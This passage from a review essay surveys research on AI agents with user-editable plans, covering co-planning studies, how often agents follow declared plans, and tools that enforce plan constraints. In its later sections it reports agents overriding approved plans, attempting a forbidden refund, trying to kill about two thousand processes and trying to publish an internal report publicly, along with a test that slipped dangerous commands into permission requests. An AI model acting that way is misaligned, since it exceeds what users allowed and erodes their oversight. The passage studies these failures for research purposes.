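The Mitsubishi project also did not test whether people better understand and trust solutions they have helped to build. Its researchers had argued that they would, and that this could matter more than efficiency when someone has to carry the solution out. In 2009, Klau and colleagues were still recommending experiments on the question.

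## Experiments with language-model agents that show an editable plan

The older experiments did not settle whether people plan better with a program, or whether they understand a plan better when they have worked on it. Both questions arose again in the mid-2020s with language-model agents. These agents can write their plans in ordinary English before they act, so users can read the plans without training. Several groups of designers added a co-planning stage, in which the user corrects the plan before the agent starts work.

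A language-model agent's plan is easier to read than one of MAPGEN's, but harder to check. MAPGEN enforced its constraints automatically, but a step such as "find a charger for the laptop" has no constraints attached, so the software usually can't tell whether an edit has broken the plan. Users have to find the problem themselves, and the experiments suggest that they often miss it.

### From a request to an accepted plan

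Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an agent from Microsoft Research that browses the web, writes and runs code, and handles files. A lead module called the Orchestrator plans the work and hands each step to a more specialised agent. A session begins as follows:

1. The user types a request. If the Orchestrator judges it unclear, it asks her a question.
2. The Orchestrator writes a plan. It can search the web first, or draw on a plan saved from an earlier task.
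3. The user edits the steps on the screen, types a message asking for changes, or asks for a new plan.
4. The Orchestrator writes an updated plan that takes account of her changes, and she reviews it again.
5. She presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept", and the agent starts work.

Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. If the user asks for a file listing the latest papers on computer use, the plan has two steps. The web agent finds the papers and collects their details, and the coding agent writes the titles, authors, dates, abstracts and links to a file.

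The Orchestrator's first plan is a straw plan like those of TRAINS-95. OpenAI's Deep Research instead asks clarifying questions before the run. Mozannar and colleagues considered writing the plan as a computer program, which would allow far more complicated plans, but chose a list of sentences because they judged that users would find it easier to understand.

They offer four hypotheses about how co-planning could help:

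- It can reveal a misunderstanding early. An agent may work for minutes or hours, so correcting it beforehand wastes much less time than correcting it afterwards.
- The user may know something relevant. Asked for a laptop charger, the agent might plan to search Amazon, while the user knows that only the manufacturer's own site sells the official one.
- The user may be better at planning in some fields than the agent is.
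- A user who has approved the steps can watch the run less closely. Magentic-UI shows a progress bar over the plan for this purpose.

The third hypothesis depends on the agent being a poor planner, so it should matter less as models improve. The first two would still apply to a perfect planner, because it could not act on preferences or facts it has not been given.

### Magentic-UI's simulated and real users

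The developers first tested Magentic-UI without a user, to check that the changes they had made for interaction had not weakened the agent. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and code, it answered 42.5% correctly, compared with about 80% for the best system on the public leaderboard in July 2025 and 92% for people. These results measure the agent's own ability, not co-planning.

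They then added a simulated user, a second language model that commented on the plan, helped when the agent asked, and supplied an answer if the agent produced none. On 162 GAIA questions, the agent alone got 30.3% right. With a simulated user running on a stronger model, the score was 42.6%. With one running on the same model as the agent but given a human-written solution plan for each question, it was 51.9%.

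These results seem too generous to be a lower bound on the value of human feedback, although Mozannar and colleagues regard them as one because a real person can step in at any time. The better-informed simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of the tasks, so as many as 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained could have come from its answers rather than a better plan. The written solutions often contained the correct answer, and the simulated user gave it away in 6% of the tasks that the agent finished, even though the researchers had tuned it not to. Real users rarely have a written solution. The experiment also switched on plan feedback and help during the run together, so their effects can't be separated.

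Twelve people, all with some experience with agents, then used the system for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes into a file, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. The system scored 74.6 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Only five of the twelve agreed that they would like to use it frequently, and most complained that it was slow.

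Participants often edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add their own preferences, and several found this easy. One said that describing changes was easier than writing a plan herself. Five found the plans wordy or disliked steps that combined several ideas. Three thought it excessive to have to approve the plan again after asking for a change. The study had no comparison group and did not measure how good the results were. It shows why people edit plans, and it supports the first two hypotheses more than the third.

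### Good first plans and bad ones

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) isolated the effect of editing by separately varying whether people could edit an agent's plan and whether they could correct the agent as it carried out each step. The researchers recruited 248 people online and divided them into four groups of 60 to 64. Each person worked through six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as setting alarms or booking flights, with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo.

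The researchers chose three tasks for which the model's first plan was flawed and three for which it was correct. They scored each final plan from 1 to 5. In the table, the first figure in each pair comes from people who let the agent run by itself, and the second from people who supervised each step.

| Task | First plan's score | Score after editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
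|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% / 0% | 10% / 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78% / 72% | 66% / 75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% / 42% | 36% / 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% / 89% | 75% / 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% / 91% | 92% / 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% / 23% | 3% / 22% |

Editing significantly improved the plan for the currency trades and significantly worsened the plans for the last four tasks. It also significantly improved the results of the currency trades and worsened those of the alarms, but had no significant effect on the results of the other tasks.

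The agent turned each main step into a single action, but the currency plan put both trades into one step, so the agent made only one of them. Splitting the step in two would fix this. The tutorial explained the rule and the screen had a button for splitting steps, yet only about one person in eight got the right result.

The good plans' scores fell, but those plans started at the top of the scale, so edits could only lower their scores or leave them unchanged. The alarm task is better evidence that editing did harm, because the final results got worse too. Across the study, people deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times, so they may sometimes have removed details that the agent needed.

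The researchers also can't separate the effect of a bad first plan from the effect of working on a task that feels risky. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, and all three good plans were for tasks they had rated as less risky.

The tasks were also unusually favourable to the agent. Every request was complete, and the researchers had written a correct sequence of actions for each in advance. Participants had no preferences to add and knew nothing relevant that the agent did not. The experiment therefore tested whether users could improve a plan by planning better than the agent, but did not test the other reasons for co-planning. The Mitsubishi experiments had the same limitation.

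Supervising the run helped more consistently than editing the plan. In the trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and people who could check each step got the right result in 23% of cases, compared with 6% for those who could not. Across all six tasks, people with both kinds of control succeeded 56% of the time and people with neither 54%, not a significant difference. When He and colleagues analysed supervision in more detail, they left out cases in which editing had made the plan worse, and the 56% rose to 58%. Those exclusions affected only the groups that could edit, so 56% is the fairer figure.

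### Whether users trusted the right plans

He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct result. They called trust "calibrated" if someone trusted a plan with the top score or distrusted a plan with a lower score. Trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in every group, so letting people edit plans did not help them judge the plans. Between 79% and 97% of the people who could not edit the flawed plans said they trusted them. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

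This measure is too harsh on users. The credit card plan scored only 3 but led to the correct result in more than 70% of cases, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for the trip to Japan scored 5, but the agent failed 94% of the time when it ran alone. Participants could see only the plan, and the plan's score was sometimes a poor guide to the result. Still, the currency plan never worked unless someone changed it, and at least 80% of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

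Editing made people less confident in the plan and increased their mental load, time pressure and frustration, but it did not change their overall trust in the assistant. The researchers estimated that the study would take half an hour, but people with both kinds of control took longer and were paid for an extra ten minutes. Their results were hardly better.

### A plan inside a document

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts an agent into a document editor for scientists and lets them do more with its plan than edit it once. A researcher highlights a question in her project notes, the agent proposes several plans, and she picks one. The plan appears in her document as a list that she can edit like any other text. She can assign each step to the agent or to herself, for instance by having the agent search for papers and choosing the research question herself.

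She can run all the steps at once or one at a time. After each step she can correct the output, perhaps by removing irrelevant papers, and then change the rest of the plan based on what she has learned. Feng and colleagues call this interleaving, because planning and execution alternate.

If a user changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa deletes the later steps and writes new ones, rather than changing the plan as little as possible (minimal perturbation). Some participants wanted to keep the old steps because the results from those steps were still useful.

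Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in computing and related fields spent about 25 minutes with Cocoa and about 25 minutes with a chat window. Both versions used the same GPT-4o agent, literature search tools and document editor. Participants worked on open questions from their own projects, so, unlike the people in the *Plan-Then-Execute* study, they cared about the answers and knew things the agent did not.

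Participants found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3 for the chat window, and nobody rated it lower than the chat window. Their usefulness ratings were the same for both. For ease of use, the median was 4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for chat, not a significant difference. Feng and colleagues conclude that Cocoa improved steering "without sacrificing ease-of-use", but a study of only 16 people could easily have missed a modest loss in ease of use.

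Participants also spent less of the session just reading what the agent had produced, 34% with Cocoa compared with 54% with chat. With Cocoa, they spent 15% correcting outputs or doing steps themselves, compared with 3% on the nearest equivalent in chat. They edited about a third of the 86 steps they completed and reassigned about a sixth, leaving most of the agent's proposals as they were.

The study shows that people felt more in control, but not that they did better work, because nobody graded the research they produced in the sessions. It can't isolate the effect of the editable plan either, because Cocoa also differed from the chat window in its division of steps, its option to pause after each step and its editable outputs. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing versions with some of these features removed, such as an editable plan that users can't run step by step.

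### A plan as a graph

AMBIPOM shows a plan as a graph instead of a list. He, Kim and colleagues (2026) built it at Megagon Labs in California and describe it in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*. (This He is not the lead author of *Plan-Then-Execute*.) Each box in the graph is a subtask for one of four agents, which specialise in code, mathematics, web search and everyday reasoning. Arrows show which results each box passes to others. To find the average number of chapters in the *Harry Potter* books, for example, a search box might find the counts and a mathematics box average them. The user can run a single box and inspect its result before running the rest.

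She can change the plan by sending a message about all of it or only about boxes she selects, or by adding, deleting, rewriting and connecting boxes by hand. She can also merge several boxes into one or split one into several, and the language model can do either for her at a click.

The developers tested AMBIPOM on 13 volunteers from an industrial research laboratory, all of whom used language models daily or constantly. Each answered eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born, starting each time from a plan that might contain errors. They did half the questions with the full system and half with a basic version that had the same editable graph. In the basic version, they could edit the plan by hand and send messages about the whole plan, but they couldn't use the merging and splitting tools or send messages about selected boxes. The comparison therefore tested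 those extra features, and can't show whether a graph is better than a list or than no visible plan.

| Average per question or rating | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71% | 63% |
| Completeness of the plan, out of 3 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 8.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Mental effort of editing the graph, out of 7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The percentages correspond to 37 and 33 correct answers out of 52, too small a difference to show that the extra tools did harm. The developers had predicted that the tools would help people get more answers right, but they did not. He and colleagues report that the tools mainly made the work feel easier, and suggest that better editing tools moved the effort from writing changes to checking them.

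Many participants inspected intermediate results early in the session but later accepted answers that merely looked plausible, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. The study doesn't show that trust grew, although the researchers report a rise from 3.6 out of 7 before the study to 5.5 during it, because the two figures measure different things. The first is for trust in the accuracy of what language models say in general, and the second is for trust in AMBIPOM's automatic merging and splitting.

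### Rewriting the whole plan or only a part

A user who asks for a change has to decide how much of the plan the model may change. Some of AMBIPOM's users were afraid to ask it to regenerate the whole plan. One compared doing so to "rolling a dice" and worried that it would "blow up" a plan that was mostly right.

The developers tested this without users. They damaged 200 correct plans in controlled ways to make 1,150 broken ones, and gave the model an instruction describing each repair. In one condition, the model saw and rewrote the whole plan. In another, it saw only the boxes that needed work and had to keep the selection's inputs and outputs the same.

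The researchers also ran the repaired plans for arithmetic problems. Rewriting the whole plan led to a correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 55% for rewriting only part of it. But when the model only had to reword a step, partial rewrites did slightly better, at 90% against 86%. When it had to add a missing step, partial rewrites succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 86% for full rewrites.

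Suppose, for example, that the bakery's plan is to collect Friday's orders, look up the addresses and then put the stops in order. The owner selects the second step and asks the model to also look up when each customer's gate closes. The model can add this to the step, but the step may still pass on only the addresses. The last step then never receives the closing times, and the bread arrives at a locked gate. A model that rewrites the whole plan can change the last step too.

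The users' fears were mostly unfounded, at least on this test. When the model rewrote the whole plan, on average it left at least 97% of the other boxes unchanged for every kind of repair. But its instructions named exactly which boxes to change, and users are often vaguer than that. The researchers also tried 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced naturally, with another language model simulating the user. Whole-plan feedback repaired about 20 of them, and partial feedback repaired one. The simulated user had to find the fault as well as describe it, which made partial feedback harder to give, and real faults were often spread across the plan.

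MAPGEN avoided this trade-off when a user moved one activity, because its constraints recorded which other activities depended on it. Language-model planners need some substitute for that record before users can safely edit part of a plan. One suggestion, from He and colleagues, is to preview how an edit would change the connections between boxes and warn users about any that no longer match.

### What better first plans would change

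Participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute*, Cocoa and AMBIPOM experiments used planners based on GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. AMBIPOM's developers tested how much the choice of model matters by having three models plan the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 67 plans that were faulty or the software could not read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28, and GPT-5-mini produced five.

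If this trend holds, the first plan will more often be sound, as in the lower half of the *Plan-Then-Execute* table, and editing a sound plan can only damage it. Asking everyone to review every plan would then waste their time and sometimes make the plan worse. Under Horvitz's rule, the agent would ask for approval only when the user is likely enough to want something different.

But these questions were short and had definite answers. Agents now attempt much longer jobs, and a model that reliably plans a five-step calculation may still plan a week of work badly. An agent that plans well also may not know what the user has left unsaid. Most of the edits that Magentic-UI's participants made before a run expressed preferences, and without them an agent could have planned faultlessly and still ordered the wrong pizza.

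### Typing a change or making it by hand

Ferguson and Allen had doubted that any interface other than language could be flexible and expressive enough for this kind of work. AMBIPOM's users could either edit the plan by hand or send messages. With the basic version, they said that editing by hand matched their intentions better than messages did (6.4 against 5.6 out of 7) but took more mental effort (4.4 against 4.0). The full version showed the same pattern. Overall, five users preferred the automatic merging and splitting, four preferred messages about the whole plan, four preferred messages about a part, and none preferred plain editing by hand.

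Users combined methods, often sending a message to make a large change and then fixing the details by hand. Of their 178 messages, 169 were instructions, such as to split a box or use another box's result. They used language mostly to edit the graph more quickly, and seldom to discuss the plan's purpose.

These results count against the strong form of the claim, since people found editing by hand more exact for some changes. They support a weaker form, that language is the easiest way to make large changes. The two methods also overlap, because a box in the graph contains a sentence and editing it means writing. None of the experiments tested speech, the kind of language Ferguson and Allen had in mind.

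AMBIPOM doesn't meet Ferguson and Allen's condition that a graphical interface treat the user's actions as meaningful communication, because it applies manual edits exactly as the user made them, without consulting the model. Magentic-UI comes closer because its Orchestrator treats the user's edited plan as feedback and writes an updated plan in response. None of the experiments described here compares these two designs, though the difference could matter a great deal to a user who changes one step and forgets that another depends on it.

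### Building a plan in small pieces

MAPGEN's operators said they understood a plan better when they built it a few activities at a time. Several of Cocoa's users also worked in small increments, running one step and checking or correcting the list of papers it produced before moving on. One explained that an early mistake would otherwise waste all the later steps. Others let the whole plan run and corrected it as they went, because that saved time.

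The preferences of Cocoa's users also varied with the task. For literature reviews, which follow a familiar pattern, they liked to see the full plan at the start. For brainstorming, a few wanted to decide each step only after seeing the result of the previous one. MAPGEN's operators had a stronger reason to work on a plan in parts, because they had hundreds of activities to understand. On three of the four benchmarks its developers used, Magentic-UI's median plan had two steps, so it hardly needed dividing.

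None of these experiments tested the claim itself, because none measured understanding. Unlike the TAPs, the participants did not have to explain or defend a plan. A direct test would show some people a whole plan at once and others the same plan one step at a time, with the same error in both, and count how many in each group found it. The *Plan-Then-Execute* currency plan would suit this test, since its error was simple to fix and most people missed it.

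## What happens to the plan once a language-model agent starts work

In most language-model agents, the plan a user accepts is text that the model reads, along with the rest of its context, before choosing each action. The effect of a user's correction to the plan therefore depends on plan adherence, which is how closely the agent's actions follow the plan it stated or the user approved.

### The same edit in two planners

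Suppose a field vehicle has from 10:00 to 12:00 for a one-hour drive and a 30-minute survey of the ground ahead. The plan puts the drive first, and the operator asks the software to move the survey before it.

A constraint planner like MAPGEN's stores this as a rule that the drive cannot start until the survey has ended. Propagation then limits the survey's start to between 10:00 and 10:30, and the drive's to between 10:30 and 11:00. Every schedule the planner can now return has the survey first. If another rule requires the drive to start by 10:15, no schedule satisfies both, and the planner has to leave something out or report a conflict.

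With a language-model agent, the edit changes the text to "1. Survey the ground. 2. Drive." The model will probably survey first. But if the camera returns an error, it may drive anyway, or take one photograph and count that as the survey. Nothing in the software blocks the command to drive. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, describe the plans in coding agents' instructions as only advisory, and suggest that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it.

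The planner guarantees only that the schedule follows the rules someone has encoded. It doesn't guarantee what happens in the field, so a survey of the wrong patch of ground would satisfy the rule. The operator probably wants the survey so that the drive can avoid soft sand. A language model can use that reason if she states it, but the planner has no way to represent it.

### How often agents follow their own plans

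Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write a plan and then checked whether the agents followed it. They used three models and four sets of test tasks, and ran everything three times. After writing its plan, the agent worked in the usual loop of choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing the next. A separate program then matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. A run counted as preserving the plan if every step the program could check appeared in the planned order, with any number of other actions in between.

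| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household chores (ALFWorld) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Using websites (Mind2Web) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three sets, which leaves out Gemma's 12%. The paper's text also gives higher figures for WebArena than its table does.

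A single skipped step counts as a failure, so these numbers don't mean that the agents ignored most of their plans. An agent with an 80% chance of following each step would complete a six-step plan in order only about 26% of the time. DeepSeek's results on the household chores are close to this, with 37% of plans preserved at four or five steps and 21% at six or seven. The agents preserved almost none of the chore plans with eight or more steps, whichever model wrote them.

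Some agents skipped steps and went on to later ones, and others got stuck. One agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. It heated the tomato, then spent the rest of its listed actions mostly opening, closing and examining the microwave. Agents had at most 24 actions per task, so they could run out before finishing a long plan.

Departing from a plan can also be sensible. The same agent had planned to look for the tomato in the fridge or on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then took the tomato from the countertop. If it had kept to the fridge, it would have followed its first idea more closely but not found the tomato.

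It is also hard to tell whether an agent followed a plan. Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 of the household runs, and they agreed on only 71. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The checking program's agreement was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other, so it did about as well as a person, but the exact percentages are uncertain. The program also has more chances to make a mistake on a long plan, so some of the decline with length may come from errors in the measurement.

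Having a plan barely changed the results. With a plan, DeepSeek completed 48% of the household chores, up from 44% without one, and fixed 36% of the software bugs, down from 38%.

### Agents that override a plan

The agents in that study wrote their own plans. Liu and colleagues tested how agents treat a plan someone else wrote, which is closer to the position of an agent whose user has edited its plan. They ran SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair real software projects, 21,120 times with four models. Its standard instructions describe four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch with tests. The researchers removed, added and reordered stages.

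Earlier work by Jia and colleagues (2025) had used language models to judge whether an agent's actions matched its plan. Liu and colleagues considered this costly and potentially unstable, so they calculated a score from three fractions:

- coverage: the share of the plan's stages that the agent carried out
- order: the share of stages in the right relative order, counting the first time the agent did each one
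- fidelity: a fraction that falls below 1 if the agent did kinds of work the plan did not mention

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the coverage, order and fidelity scores. An agent that reads the code, patches it and submits the result skips two of the four stages. It gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, for an overall score of 0.63. An agent that does all four stages but writes its test before reading the code gets 1, 0.75 and 1, for an overall score of 0.91. In the paper's examples of these two patterns, neither agent fixed the bug.

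The closest equivalent to the operator's edit was a plan that put the patch before the reproduction test. DeepSeek-V3 often followed this order, but Devstral-small, a model specialised for coding, kept writing the test first. Its average order score in successful runs was 0.75, the same score an agent gets by keeping the original order. Devstral-small had probably learned a routine in training that overrode the instruction. A user whose edit matched that routine would not notice the problem.

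Liu and colleagues found that all four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with no plan. But the models that followed the plan more closely were not always more successful, and they don't conclude that agents should always follow it. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easy bugs and follow the plan on hard ones. For each model, there were between 4 and 16 bugs that it fixed reliably only without a plan. In those cases, the plan had made the model write a reproduction test that was wrong, and the model kept changing its patch to pass it.

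Leaving a stage out of the plan did more harm than giving no plan. This matters for editing because users in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment deleted steps more often than they made any other change. Part of the harm came from an unusual failure, though. When the plan lacked the reproduction stage, DeepSeek-R1 stopped writing its commands in the required format on 349 of the 497 bugs.

Repeating the standard plan to the model every five steps improved the success rate of all four models. On a harder set of bugs, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, average adherence to the plan fell by 13%, but that figure is based on only 31 bugs because the models fixed so few.

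Neither study tested the strongest commercial models of 2026, which probably follow plans better. The studies also didn't include users, so they don't show how agents treat a step that a person has just corrected.

### Making the edit binding

To guarantee that an edit to the plan holds, designers have to add software outside the language model that can block actions that violate it. The older approach used the model to translate and a separate planner to plan. In the 2023 system LLM+P, a language model translated a problem from English into the formal language of classical planners, and one of those planners solved it. A person still had to write the description of the available actions.

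In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a looser arrangement called LLM-Modulo. The language model suggests a complete plan, and external critics, including programs that check the plan against a formal model, report what is wrong with it. The language model then revises the plan until the critics find no more errors. This relies on the language model to produce plausible ideas about almost anything, which it does well, but not to judge them.

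Both designs can guarantee that the plan obeys the rules, but the rules may be wrong. For example, the model may translate the operator's request as "the survey starts before the drive starts". The solver would then accept a plan in which the vehicle sets off one minute into the survey. To catch this error, the operator has to read the rule as well as the plan, and the rule is not written in English. If a language model then carries out the verified plan, it can still depart from it, as it can from any other plan.

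Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, moved the check to the moment of action. In their system, Agent-C, a developer writes rules such as "before this command, the agent must have made that one successfully". With a rule that the survey must come before the drive, it would work as follows:

1. The model begins to write a command to drive.
2. Agent-C adds the command to its record of what the agent has done and turns the record and the rule into a logical formula.
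3. A solver, a program that finds out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, checks the formula. The record contains no survey, so the check fails.
4. Agent-C makes the model write a different command, with a penalty against repeating the old one, until a command passes or the attempts run out.

The researchers tested this on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the company's rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7%. In one case, Claude tried to send a refund to the wrong account although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, both followed the rules 100% of the time, as the design should ensure. They also completed slightly more tasks within the rules, with Claude rising from 71.8% to 75.2% and GPT-5 from 66.1% to 70.6%. Blocking a forbidden action seems to have led the models to a permitted one that worked.

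This approach requires modelling work. The shop's policy is a single sentence requiring the agent to confirm who the customer is, by e-mail address or by name and postcode, before doing anything. The rule that Kamath and colleagues print for it covers only the command that looks up an order and only one way of identifying the customer. It has three conditions, two of which need access to the shop's records. The whole policy would need similar rules for the other commands. They report that leading language models can translate policies into such rules, which reduces the labour but brings back the risk of a wrong translation.

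A rule about order also doesn't require the agent to do anything, since an agent that never surveys and never drives still satisfies "survey before drive."

Oota and colleagues enforced plans differently, by putting the plan's structure into the program that runs the agent. One version, which split the task into subgoals and gave them to the agent in turn, raised DeepSeek's success from 48% to 84% on the household chores and from 36% to 44% on software bugs. The best result on the chores, 92%, came from a version that tried about three plans for each task and picked the most promising attempt, so extra attempts helped. Versions that kept to a single plan without revising it reached only 56% on the chores. On software bugs, they finished every step within their limits in only 1% of tasks, so forcing the agent to take the steps in order didn't ensure that it could finish them.

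The simplest way to constrain an agent is to withhold its tools until the user approves a plan. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that hands planning to an assistant model with no tools for changing files. The user either approves the resulting plan or sends it back with comments. In an earlier design, the main agent switched itself into a planning mode, but it sometimes failed to switch back and a person had to intervene. Once the user approves the plan, the agent has its full set of tools and can depart from the plan.

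### What users of coding agents do with plans

Programmers have used agents with editable plans for longer than most people, and their sessions leave records. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, which were about how to do the work. Claude took about 16 actions per user message when it made most of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions.

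Users also appear to take plans more seriously than other requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, but only 3% of its requests to run a particular command. This is the best available evidence that people read plans, because rejecting one takes some thought, or at least a reason. But the company doesn't explain why people rejected plans. They may have found mistakes, remembered something they had forgotten to ask for, or changed their minds about the task.

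Developers describe planning as a way to avoid trouble later. One told the interviewers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that it was better to have a design up front than to change code afterwards. A developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) reviewed plans because his requests were vague and he didn't want the agent to do a lot of expensive work on the wrong thing. Another found code easier to check when it followed his own specification.

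Developers have also worked out their own remedies for poor adherence. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that developers kept the plan visible throughout the work because they didn't trust the agent to remember it. This is similar to Liu and colleagues' periodic reminders, although the developers did it by hand. One described agents as "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Some had one model write the plan and another criticise it until the two agreed, which leaves the user less to review.

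Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an earlier study by Anthropic, in which the number of times the company's own staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal website that summarises the study, new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

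Trust explains less of this change than it appears to. The software originally asked for approval of every action, so part of the rise may come only from people finding the setting that turns this off. People who disliked working with the agent also probably gave up long before their 750th session.

All these usage figures come from the company that makes the agent, and outsiders can't check them. The records can't show whether a user read a plan before approving it, because an approval looks the same either way. They also can't show what the user would have caught by reading it, or what became of the code afterwards, as Anthropic acknowledges. Public records help little. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found that few open-source projects keep plan files, although many developers probably have them on their own machines.

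### The case against reviewing plans

As agents improve, checking their plans could come to cost more than it saves. A simple calculation shows why. Reviewing a plan is worthwhile when

q × d × a × L > C

Here q is the probability that the plan has a fault that matters, d is the probability that the user notices it, a is the probability that the agent follows her correction, L is the time she loses if the agent carries out a faulty plan, and C is the time she takes to review a plan. Suppose a review takes three minutes, a faulty run loses her 20, she notices half of all faults, and the agent always follows corrections. Reviewing then saves her time on average only if more than 30% of plans are faulty. If the agent follows her corrections only 60% of the time, the threshold rises to 50%.

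Better agents will make fewer faulty plans, so q should fall. The remaining faults will be harder to spot, so d should fall too. Faster agents can repeat a failed run in less time, which reduces L. Longer tasks have longer plans, so C grows. Only the change in a favours reviewing. On this view, the user should let the agent work and look at the result, which she has to check anyway.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people who edited sound plans made some of them worse, and they usually trusted bad plans. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade agents' plans for household chores. The grades barely predicted whether the agents succeeded, with correlations no higher than 0.18, where 1 is a perfect match. People may also learn little about a plan's chances by reading it, although the grader was a small model and people may judge better.

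People also tire of approving requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89%. Anthropic used these results to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome, and the testers were working in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose. But the gap is too large for either point to account for it. The developer Simon Willison noted that the check still misses 11% of dangerous commands, but he agreed that constantly asking people to click "OK" will not make agents safe.

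This is strong evidence against asking people to approve every command, but weaker evidence against showing them plans. A user might see a hundred permission requests in a day, nearly all of them routine, but only a few plans, and each plan concerns what she wants, which she knows more about than the agent does. The two figures from Anthropic's users, 39% and 3%, suggest that people behave very differently in the two cases. If every rejected plan had contained a fault that would have wasted 20 minutes, each three-minute review would have saved nearly eight minutes on average. Many of the faults were surely smaller, and people may ask for a plan mainly when they expect trouble, but the average saving could be half as large and still exceed the time spent reviewing.

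The argument also assumes that L shrinks, but it will grow as agents take on longer jobs, and some mistakes can't be undone. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Also, q includes well-made plans that miss a preference the user never stated, and better planning alone won't make these less common.

Reviewing the plan would not have prevented every kind of damage, however. Anthropic describes one agent that tried to shut down about two thousand running processes in the middle of a long session, and another that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The automatic check stopped both. Neither action is likely to have appeared in a plan, and the second agent tried to publish the report only because the upload had failed. A user who approves a sensible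 plan can still need protection from what the agent does when it meets an obstacle.

In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers who spend time on plans said that vague plans made agents misread goals. But they also said they could not tell in advance how much guidance an agent would need, or when guiding it would take more effort than it saved them.

Nobody has yet tested the question directly with current agents. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* proposes taking one open-source Salesforce project and comparing changes that came with a plan file to changes that did not, to see how quickly developers merged each kind and how often they had to undo it. The comparison would control for the author and size of each change, but it would probably still mislead, because developers are more likely to write a plan for a difficult change.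 A company that runs a coding agent could run a better test by showing the plan to a randomly chosen half of its users and measuring how much work each half later threw away.
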